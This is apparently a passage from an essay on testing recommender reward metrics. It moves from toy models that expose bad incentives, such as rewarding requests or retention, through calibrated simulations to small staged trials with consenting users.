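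Bad metrics are easy to expose in a toy environment. Researchers can build a recommender that they know is bad for users and see whether it scores well. In Carvalho's model, a recommender that solves its users' problems loses its reward, because contented users make no requests. A company considering rewarding requests for new connections could learn this in an afternoon, without putting anyone at risk. If a metric fails in a simple world where every quantity is known, its defenders should explain why it would work better in a complicated one. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the simple world may lack whatever would make the metric fail in the real one.

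A toy model can also help researchers decide what to measure in a field trial and how long to run it. In the outrage example, the trial has to run past the second visit to catch the reversal, and researchers need to estimate s, the return rate after repeated exposure. If the other two rates are known and the true value of s is 0.85, the trial would need about 1,750 people who came back after their first exposure to have an 80% chance of distinguishing s from 0.825. Since 30% leave after the first exposure, it would have to start with about 2,500 people.

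### From toy model to staged trial

These uses suggest that a company that wants to reward retention can start with a toy model to find which assumptions decide the result. This produces a short list of conditions, such as "s is above 0.825" or "unhappy users rarely leave", rather than a forecast. A toy model is suited to exploring what might happen. Ye and colleagues ask for stronger checks on claims about why it happens, and stronger checks still on policy recommendations.

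The next stage is a simulation calibrated with estimates of the numbers that determine the outcome, including how much they vary between users. The company should test the simulation on past ranking changes that were left out of the fitting, and run it with several plausible sets of rules. If the predicted effects of the new reward differ between sets, the company knows what the trial must test. It should also record the predicted range for each outcome before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

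A staged trial can then begin with a small group of consenting adults, randomly assigned to recommenders that differ only in their reward. Besides return visits, the company would measure satisfaction, hostility and whom people follow, and decide in advance which results would end the trial. Later stages could assign whole communities, to capture effects that spread between friends. Creators will have little reason to adapt while only 1% of users have the new ranking, so the company should keep tracking what creators post as it raises the share to 10% and then 50%.

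The experiment on X suggests that people may keep following accounts they found under a new ranking, so restoring the old one may not undo the effects. The first groups of users given a new ranking should therefore be small, even when the simulations look reassuring.
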